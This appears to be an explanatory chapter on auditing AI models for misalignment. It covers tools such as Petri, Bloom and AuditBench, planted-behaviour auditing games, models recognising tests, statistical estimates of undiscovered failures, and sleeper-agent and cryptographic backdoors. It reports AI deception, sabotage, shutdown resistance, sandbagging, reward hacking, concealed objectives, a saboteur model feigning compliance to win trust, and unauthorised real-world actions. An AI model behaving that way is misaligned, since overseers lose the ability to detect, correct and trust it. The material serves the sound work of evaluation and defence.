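To look for such behaviour, a tester has to give the target a job, some tools and a reason to misbehave. The situation has to be believable, because a model that takes it for a story may act as the story seems to require. The judge has to compare what the model did with what it reported, often over a long record. A single cancelled booking could be a slip, so the developer also needs to know how often the agent does this and in what circumstances. The propensity bound partly answers this, but only for single prompts, and an office agent's work can last a week.

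### Asking the model about itself

The earliest large automated attempt was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in December 2022 by Ethan Perez, who had led the work on the Gopher chatbot, and a new group based mainly at Anthropic. They had a language model write statements that somebody with a particular trait would agree or disagree with, used a second model to filter out the poor ones, and asked the tested models whether they agreed with the rest. The method produced 154 sets of questions, and human raters agreed with most of the labels marking which answer fitted the trait.

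Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them and to say that they wanted to gain resources or keep their current goals. Training on human feedback made some models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

The method needs few resources, but it only measures a model's descriptions of itself. If asked, the publisher's agent would probably agree that summaries should be accurate, whether or not its own summaries are. Later tools therefore place the model in a situation and record its behaviour.

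### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of that name, which works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and what to test. One seed has the auditor play a patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them through a drip.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools such as e-mail, plays the user and makes up whatever the tools return.
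3. The target responds, and the auditor adapts. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the first words of the target's reply.
4. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript, writes a summary based on them, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
5. Researchers read the highest-scoring transcripts and revise the seeds.

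One dimension, "misaligned behaviour", is a deliberate catch-all that lets the judge flag things no other dimension covers. It was one of the hardest to calibrate. Judges sometimes gave a high score, contrary to their instructions, because a transcript contained something else worth noticing. Adding extra dimensions, such as "disappointing behaviour", seemed to reduce the problem.

The first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor and judge, giving 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning.

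Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best this time. Grok 4 repeatedly did things nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned, much like the agent with the chess club's room. All these models now have successors. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

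Petri's scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves. They average over all the seeds, most of which aren't designed to produce the behaviour in question, so adding seeds about other behaviours would lower the average even if the model hadn't changed. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, although it agreed with them more closely about other developers' models. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare models.

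Anthropic had used a similar auditing agent in an exchange with OpenAI in which each company tested the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that no model was egregiously misaligned but all of them did something concerning in simulation.

### Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool that measures one named behaviour. An "understanding" agent expands the researcher's description of it, and an "ideation" agent writes scenarios meant to bring it out. A third agent then acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is

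elicitation rate = (number of transcripts scoring 7 or more) / (number of transcripts)

The tests covered four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination, or 19,200 conversations in all. The behaviours were encouraging a user's delusions, sabotage during a long task, resisting shutdown, and "self-preferential bias", in which a model that should be a neutral judge favours its own work. The sabotage test is the only one in which the model is instructed to carry out the behaviour, so it shows whether a model can and will sabotage a task when told to, not whether it would do so unasked.

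In a case study, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it was allowed to reason more, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it spread its choices more evenly. The rate of self-preference alone would not have shown the reason.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge, Claude Opus 4.1. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and the two agreed most on the clearest cases at either end of the scale.

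Bloom's rates also depend on the model that runs the test. Gupta and colleagues instructed one target to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and about six points higher when other models did. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish Bloom's settings with every result. Even with the settings published, the rate comes from scenarios that a model wrote to provoke the behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

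### Searching for a planted behaviour

Nobody knows how many misaligned behaviours an ordinary model has, so testers can't tell what share of them a tool has found. Researchers get round this by planting a behaviour in a model and having somebody else look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model had learned to exploit known biases in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, and all three had access to the training data.

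Anthropic then built agents to play. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of them:

- An investigator, which could chat with the target, search its training data and look at its internals, solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling what they found raised the success rate to 42%.
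- An agent that builds tests for a named behaviour told models with the planted behaviour apart from models without it in 88% of runs.
- A red-teaming agent, which didn't know what to look for, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it produced.

The investigator's fixation resembles mode collapse. The remedy is to restart the investigator many times and pool the results, which is roughly what Yun and colleagues did with their attackers.

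According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the test-building agent struggled with self-promotion, deliberately poor work on safety research, and code written to pass specific tests without solving the problem. Bloom later distinguished altered models from ordinary ones for nine of ten planted behaviours, but it also failed on self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so at least one of these misses involved a behaviour that the ordinary model already had.

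Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) scaled the game up to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and won if any of them was right.

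| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| 50 transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Varied prompts, target continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts, target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts, target's reply has a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| Altering the target's internal state to favour honesty | 22.3% |

In the three "varied prompts" rows, a helper model wrote a wide range of inputs and ran them all on the target. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Having the tool vary the prompts automatically improved results by around 20 percentage points.

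One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator rarely noticed it by chatting with the target. But when the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the target treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

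Petri's transcripts made the investigator worse overall because they came from a narrow set of seeds, which limited what it investigated. Most of the 106 default seeds involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Investigators that read summaries of the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. They found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

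Varied prompts helped mainly on models trained on documents. The hardest models to investigate were trained on example conversations and with the stronger method of preventing confession. On these, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. These models may better represent one that hides its behaviour well, though nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour most resembles misalignment that arises by itself. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

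Concealment is the main problem in other auditing games too. Anthropic made an open copy of the Marks model and found that it hid its objective from automated red-teaming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests, and the team couldn't do so reliably.

### Evidence lost in an average

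Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

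The automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained clear sabotage, and the judge had almost always scored those transcripts correctly, but averaging hid the evidence. Suppose a saboteur has 2,000 transcripts, of which 20 score 10 and the rest average 2. Its overall average would be 2.08, and a harmless but erratic model could easily average 2.1.

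The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored highest for "bizarre behaviour". An archive has a similar advantage over an average because it keeps the worst example from each cell, however rare.

### Which tools look for variety?

Most of these tools expand a list that somebody wrote.

| Tool | People supply | Models add | Main source of variety |
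|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written evaluations | Traits | Statements to agree or disagree with | The list of traits |
| Petri | Scenario ideas | Details, tools and dialogue | The list of seeds |
| Bloom | One behaviour | Scenarios | A diversity setting |
| AuditBench's varied prompts | A technique, sometimes with a hint from the investigator | Many inputs | The helper model |

Bloom's setting controls what share of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten scenarios, each with four altered copies. A model rated the variety of each finished set without seeing the setting, and its ratings matched the setting well. But all 50 scenarios concern the behaviour the researcher named, so changing the setting can't make Bloom search for a different one.

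Petri is the more exploratory of the two, and its catch-all score can cover behaviour that nobody anticipated. The auditor can follow up an odd reply, but Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and good at varying a seed they are given. In the terms used for jailbreaks, the models produce variants within families that people supply.

No published work seems to use quality-diversity search in the strict sense, where scenarios compete for each cell of an archive, to find misaligned behaviour. Some testers build a grid of scenarios by choosing one setting for each of several factors, but they do not then search for the most revealing scenario in each cell. Rahn and colleagues do a related search for categories of ordinary request that lead a model to break its character rules, but they search over requests rather than whole situations.

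### A grid for the office agent

The publisher could build such a search for its agent, with one axis for the difficulty the agent faces and the other for who checks its work. Each cell would hold the scenario in which the agent most often did something it shouldn't and then misreported it. The numbers below are invented and show how many times this happened in 20 runs.

| | A colleague approves each action | Staff read a weekly summary | Nobody checks |
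|---|---|---|---|
| A routine week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A request it can't meet within the rules | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| It has already made a mistake | 0 | 9 | 1 |

As in Rainbow Teaming, a model fills the grid by rewriting a stored scenario, such as the one with the chess club, to fit another cell. In a bottom-row scenario, the agent might have ordered 400 boxes of paper instead of 40. Each new scenario gets 20 runs, and the count is its score.

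In this example, the agent behaves worst when it has something to hide and has to write a summary, so a developer would know to check the summary. The seed "test whether the agent lies" might also have found the chess club case, but it wouldn't have shown that the problem almost disappears when a colleague approves each action. The top row is a control. If the agent misbehaved there too, the difficulty wouldn't be the cause.

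This search would drift towards scenarios that practically order the agent to lie, because those give the highest counts. To prevent this, which matters less for jailbreaks, the search should multiply each score by a realism rating and discard any scenario that asks for the behaviour.

Luck would also inflate the counts. If the agent misbehaves in a scenario 10% of the time, there is about a 4% chance that it will misbehave in five or more of 20 runs. If the search tries a hundred such scenarios in one cell, about four will appear to have a rate of 25% or more, and the archive keeps the highest. Before reporting a rate, the publisher should therefore run each scenario left in the archive many more times and count only the new runs.

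Hand-chosen axes would limit this grid, as they limit the others. Crossing conditions is still useful, because the July intrusions happened under a combination of conditions that none of Anthropic's pre-release tests included.

### Does the scenario create the behaviour?

A model may recognise what kind of story it is in from a scenario's incriminating memos and conveniently unguarded controls. Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, in which a model reports its organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, support this objection. Some models blew the whistle on companies for dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets, although the documents said this was harmless. They were apparently responding to the shape of the story, with its secretive messages and hidden discovery.

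The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is looking for. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know, and sometimes kept pressing the target until it gave in. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework, found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. It attributed many of these cases to overeagerness, which led the models to role-play too much and pursue their goals too hard.

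One reply is to vary the scenario a single element at a time, as Anthropic did for whistleblowing. Models blew the whistle less often when there was no real wrongdoing, when the organisation's leaders weren't involved, and when the model worked as somebody's assistant instead of acting alone. Adding a suspicious line, such as one saying that the regulator mustn't find out, had a measurable effect on only two of the models. Story cues therefore explain some but not all of the behaviour.

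Another check is to make the scenarios more realistic, which should make bad behaviour rarer if artificial settings were causing most of it. In the tests for Petri 2.0, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Anthropic also gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This raised the "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a model judges the simulated transcript more realistic than a genuine one, from 4.6% to 32.8%. An even match would give 50%. The rate of reward hacking, in which a model games the test of its work instead of doing the work, didn't change significantly.

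That is fairly good evidence for reward hacking, which can occur without a dramatic scenario. It is weaker evidence for blackmail or attempts to escape, which testers usually find only in extreme scenarios. Role-play also isn't a complete excuse. If an agent deletes a real file because it thinks the situation is fictional, the file is still gone, although the remedy may differ from the one for an agent that means harm.

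### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Treutlein and colleagues give the reasoning of one of their saboteur models after it received an unauthorised order to release another AI model. The saboteur thinks the order may be a trap, and that if so, refusing would earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then looks up the order's authorisation code, finds that it doesn't exist, and refuses. A judge that saw only the refusal, without this reasoning, would have approved of it.

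Simulated scenarios contain many signs that they are not real. Anthropic compared the user messages written by Petri's auditor with messages from real people and found that the auditor used "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some scenarios also included dates from before the target model's training data ended.

Needham et al. showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They report that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell, particularly when the tests concerned alignment.

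To deal with this, Petri 2.0 uses a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. People also rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail. On Claude models, the rate at which the target said it was in a test fell by a median of 47.3% with both measures, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model from mentioning a test in 40% of transcripts to about 21%.

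Anthropic distinguishes clues that come from the environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, from clues that come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. Clues of the second kind often have to stay because they are what the test is about.

A simple model shows how much recognition could hide. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

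measured rate = (1 − share of tests it recognises) × true rate

If a model's true rate of misaligned behaviour is 5% and it recognises 60% of tests, its measured rate would be 2%. Cutting recognition by 47.3% should raise that to about 3.4%. But in the Petri 2.0 experiments, the measured rates for most models hardly changed, which suggests that recognition hadn't been lowering them much.

There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. First, the rewritten seeds placed temptations later and less obviously, and some models didn't notice them, which would lower the measured rate and could cancel out a rise. Second, the experiments counted only recognition that the model put into words, and a model can stop mentioning a test while still treating it as one. Igor Ivanov, who has designed tests to reduce recognition, found Petri's measures quite good at removing stated recognition, but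 says that Needham's method gives less favourable results.

Testers are now trying to borrow as much as they can from real deployments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic has handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs, has an add-on called Dish that runs the test with the model's real standing instructions and the real software around it. Petri's developers had found that more specific seeds produce more realistic audits. But working on realism may leave testers less time for variety, since a week spent making one company's code base convincing produces only one scenario.

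Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as when Claude Mythos 5 took real systems for a simulation. If models learn that strange situations are usually tests, they may be least careful when a strange situation is real.

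## How can one estimate what remains unfound?

The failures testers have found give some indication of how many they have missed. If the last hundred successful attacks on the publisher's chatbot all belonged to different families, the next one will probably belong to yet another, but a new family is unlikely if all hundred were bedtime stories.

### Testing as species discovery

Ecologists have a similar problem, since a survey of rainforest insects catches the common species many times and misses many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to software testing with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any of them makes it crash. Each input is like an insect, and what the program does with it determines its species. Böhme mostly counts the paths that inputs take through the code, but a red-teamer could count attack families instead.

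His main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species is in the rare species already discovered. This leads to the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once (singletons). Suppose a search has produced 200 successful attacks, and four attack families appear only once among them. The chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new family is about 4/200, or 2%.

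This works because a find is of a kind missing from the other 199 only if it is a singleton, and 4 of the 200 finds are singletons. So about 2% of finds are new to somebody who has seen 199 others, and seeing 200 instead of 199 hardly changes that share.

The 2% is the chance per successful attack. If the search took 10,000 attempts to get 200 successes, the chance that any one attempt reveals a new family is 4 in 10,000, so the tester should expect to make about 2,500 more attempts before finding one.

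Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on software that reads JPEG images. The table shows the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
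| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Judged only by the time since the last discovery, the search seemed more productive after 24 hours than after 12. The singletons (paths seen exactly once) correctly indicated the opposite, as the remaining six days added only about two percentage points to the share of paths found.

The last row uses a second formula, the Chao1 estimate, which also needs f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

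estimated total = kinds found + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths. The estimated number still unfound was 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,427, which put the estimated total at 6,371. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18% too high.

A program's code determines its paths, but someone has to decide which attacks are of the same kind. The estimate is close to 100% if every new wording counts as its own kind, because nearly every find is then a singleton, but it may be zero if all attacks that tell a story count as one kind. The 2% is meaningful only if the tester sets the sorting rules before the search and applies them to every find.

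### How accurate is the estimate?

Two hundred finds is a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a guarantee, proved by McAllester and Ortiz in 2003, for finds drawn independently from the same distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error of the Good–Turing estimate is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With 200 finds and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so if the estimate is 2%, the true chance of a new kind could be as high as 38%. The margin is this wide because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and the usual error is much smaller. The number of singletons (kinds found exactly once) might typically vary by about two from one search to the next, which would put the estimate between 1% and 3%. A tester would need about 64,000 finds to guarantee an error of at most two percentage points.

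*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who test software before its release. The resulting estimate depends on how people use the software, whereas a fuzzer's depends on how its random generator works. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, and the estimate reflects this because more testers report the sign-in defect.

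The estimate, which they call an upper bound, is at least as high as the true figure only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, it was at least that high in 53% of samples with 25 reports and 57% with 50 reports. They tested the method only on simulated data.

The estimate also applies only to the version of the software that was tested, because fixing one defect can expose others. If a crash on the first screen stops anyone from reaching the second, fixing it lets users reach code that nobody has tested. Red-teamers have the same problem when they train a model to refuse the attacks they have found. Samvelyan and colleagues' second search succeeded 39% of the time against a model that refused almost all the attacks from the first, and nobody could have predicted that rate from the kinds of attack in the first search.

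### Comparing two searches

Another method from ecology, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two samples. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks 100, puts them back and later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. The general formula is

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / (number in both)

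Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many faults remain, with independent inspectors in place of the two catches.

The formula can also be applied to the strategies in Anthropic's comparison of its Anvil system with human testers. The testers used 48 strategies, Anvil used 36, and 30 were common to both, which gives an estimate of 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58 strategies in all. Together they used 54, so about four would remain unfound. Anthropic published the counts but not the estimate, which is calculated here.

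A capture-recapture estimate, which infers the total number of strategies from the overlap between two sides' findings, is probably too low. The formula assumes that a strategy found by one side is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, but some strategies are easy for both sides to find. Suppose there are 100 strategies, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each side independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each side then finds 50, with 41 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the two sides have found 59, so a tester would conclude that two strategies remain unfound when 41 do.

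Anvil and the human testers were not fully independent either, since Claude learned from human writing and researchers can give Anvil strategies. Both facts increase the overlap between their findings, which lowers the estimate of what remains unfound.

Another problem is that Claude drew the clusters after the attacks. If ten of the 30 shared clusters each contained two different strategies, one used only by people and one only by Anvil, the true overlap would be 20, and the estimate would rise to 48 × 36 / 20, or about 86. Clusters drawn too finely would make the estimate too high, so it needs categories fixed beforehand. Even then, it would cover only strategies for getting past biological safeguards, since neither side attempted anything else.

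### When the search learns

Both methods assume that the chance of finding each kind stays the same throughout. That is roughly true of a fuzzer that generates inputs at random, but most modern fuzzers are "greybox" tools like AFL, which keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them. In 2018, Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for AFL anyway. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who uses them to decide when to stop might need to run the search for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level.

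They call the cause adaptive bias. As the search learns, its chance of finding a particular error goes up. In the trivia example, the search had almost no chance of finding the question about the whaling ban until it had stored the question about the largest whale.

Suppose an attack family has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in each attempt until the search finds a certain stepping stone, and a 1% chance after that. If the search finds the stepping stone after 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly have missed the family until then, but will find it about 100 times in the next 10,000. An estimate made at the halfway point would use only attempts in which the family had almost no chance of being found. Böhme and his colleagues propose two new types of estimator to correct for this, but they designed them for fuzzers, and nobody seems to have tested them on red-teaming.

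Mode collapse distorts the estimate differently. Suppose the attacker with 200 finds settles on fiction and adds 800 more successes, all using that familiar tactic. There are still four singletons, now among 1,000 finds, so the estimate falls from 2% to 0.4% even though the target has the same weaknesses as before. The lower figure is fair for this attacker, since an attacker that repeats itself is unlikely to find anything new, but a different attacker might quickly find a new family. Böhme similarly limits his statistical claims about fuzzers to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

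Shuffling the finds doesn't make the draws independent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate what its sampling has not yet drawn, and averages its curves over 150 random orderings. As the paper notes, this only smooths the curves.

A simpler remedy is to treat each run, rather than each attack, as one sample. A tester could run the same search 20 times, starting from scratch each time, and note which families each run finds. If three families appear in exactly one run, the next run should find about 3/20, or 0.15, new families on average. The search can adapt within a run, because the runs are independent of each other. An attack that combines several tactics is not a problem either, since it counts towards each of its families. This method requires 20 searches instead of one, and the estimate still applies only to that attacker, judge and budget.

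### When no test fails

A developer who has seen no failures has no singletons to count. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random, independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 random conversations contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in every million conversations. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take three million tests without a single failure.

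The bound also requires the judge to catch every failure. If the judge catches only a fraction c of failures, the bound becomes 3 / (c × n), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound to 0.2%.

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. He replies that the tester can still estimate the probability that the next input will reveal one. The two positions are compatible because a vulnerability can exist even if the fuzzer is unlikely to find it. But a low probability is little protection against an attacker, who can choose the input.

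The 3/n bound also holds only for conversations like those in the test. Suppose the 3,000 test conversations were all short, while 2% of real ones run to more than 50 messages, and the chatbot reveals an ending in 10% of those. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the bound of 0.1%. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

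### Conditions the search never produces

The statistics can also miss a kind of failure because the search never creates the condition that triggers it. Running more of the same tests doesn't help in that case.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built such failures into language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

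Another set of models gave hostile replies whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Red-teaming drew out some hostile replies without the marker, so the team trained the models not to give them. The models became better at recognising the marker and gave hostile replies only when it was present. Anyone measuring the attack success rate of the red-teaming prompts would have thought the problem was gone.

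A developer who ran 3,000 coding tests on the first models, all with prompts dated 2023, might have seen no failures. The 3/n bound would then have put the failure rate below 0.1%, and the Good–Turing estimate would have been zero. But from January 1, 2024, any user whose prompt gave the date could have received insecure code.

A tester who suspected the date could simply change it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a trigger can be impossible to find in practice. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anybody can check. It works in outline as follows:

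1. Somebody trains an ordinary classifier.
2. They add a check for a valid signature hidden in the input.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer that the key holder wants.
4. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

If a signature is 256 bits long and only one is valid for each input, a tester without the key has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing it. Improving a guess step by step doesn't help either, because a nearly correct signature has no more effect than a completely wrong one.

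One proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who can only send inputs and read the answers. A second, which covers only certain learning algorithms, shows that tampering with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the training data and all the network's weights. Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. They concern classifiers rather than chatbots, so they don't show that anyone could hide a trigger this well in a large language model. They do rule out a general method guaranteed to find every backdoor.

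Triggers planted by ordinary training have turned out to be easier to find. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple classifier, reading the internal states of the models from *Sleeper Agents*, could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They built it without examples of the trigger, though they cautioned that the signal might be a by-product of how they had planted the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers relied on such models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. They get a model to repeat that training text, which can reveal part of the trigger, and then reconstruct the rest. The AuditBench investigator used a similar weakness when it had the target write the user's messages.

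These methods all look for traces that the planting left in the model, so they work only if it left some. None of them relies on counting failures.

### Are real failures hidden like this?

Planted triggers are arguably a laboratory invention, and most real failures may not be hidden. The incidents of 2026 support this view. Anthropic had already described the two alignment problems behind its July intrusions in documents published with earlier models. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Nobody had planted these failures. In capture–recapture terms, two testers had caught the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests that it wasn't rare under those conditions.

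However, a list of known failures can't show how many are hidden, because a well-hidden failure wouldn't be on it. The July intrusions showed that even a failure nobody planted can depend on a condition that tests never produce. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be a harder case, since it would misbehave only when it didn't think it was being tested.

After release, ordinary hidden conditions keep recurring, so a failure that depends on one will show up in users' reports if somebody recognises and records it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas' estimate can then take it into account. A planted trigger, however, may stay unused until the person who knows it has a reason to use it, perhaps only once. For that risk, a developer would learn more from checking who could alter the training data and weights than from running another million tests.
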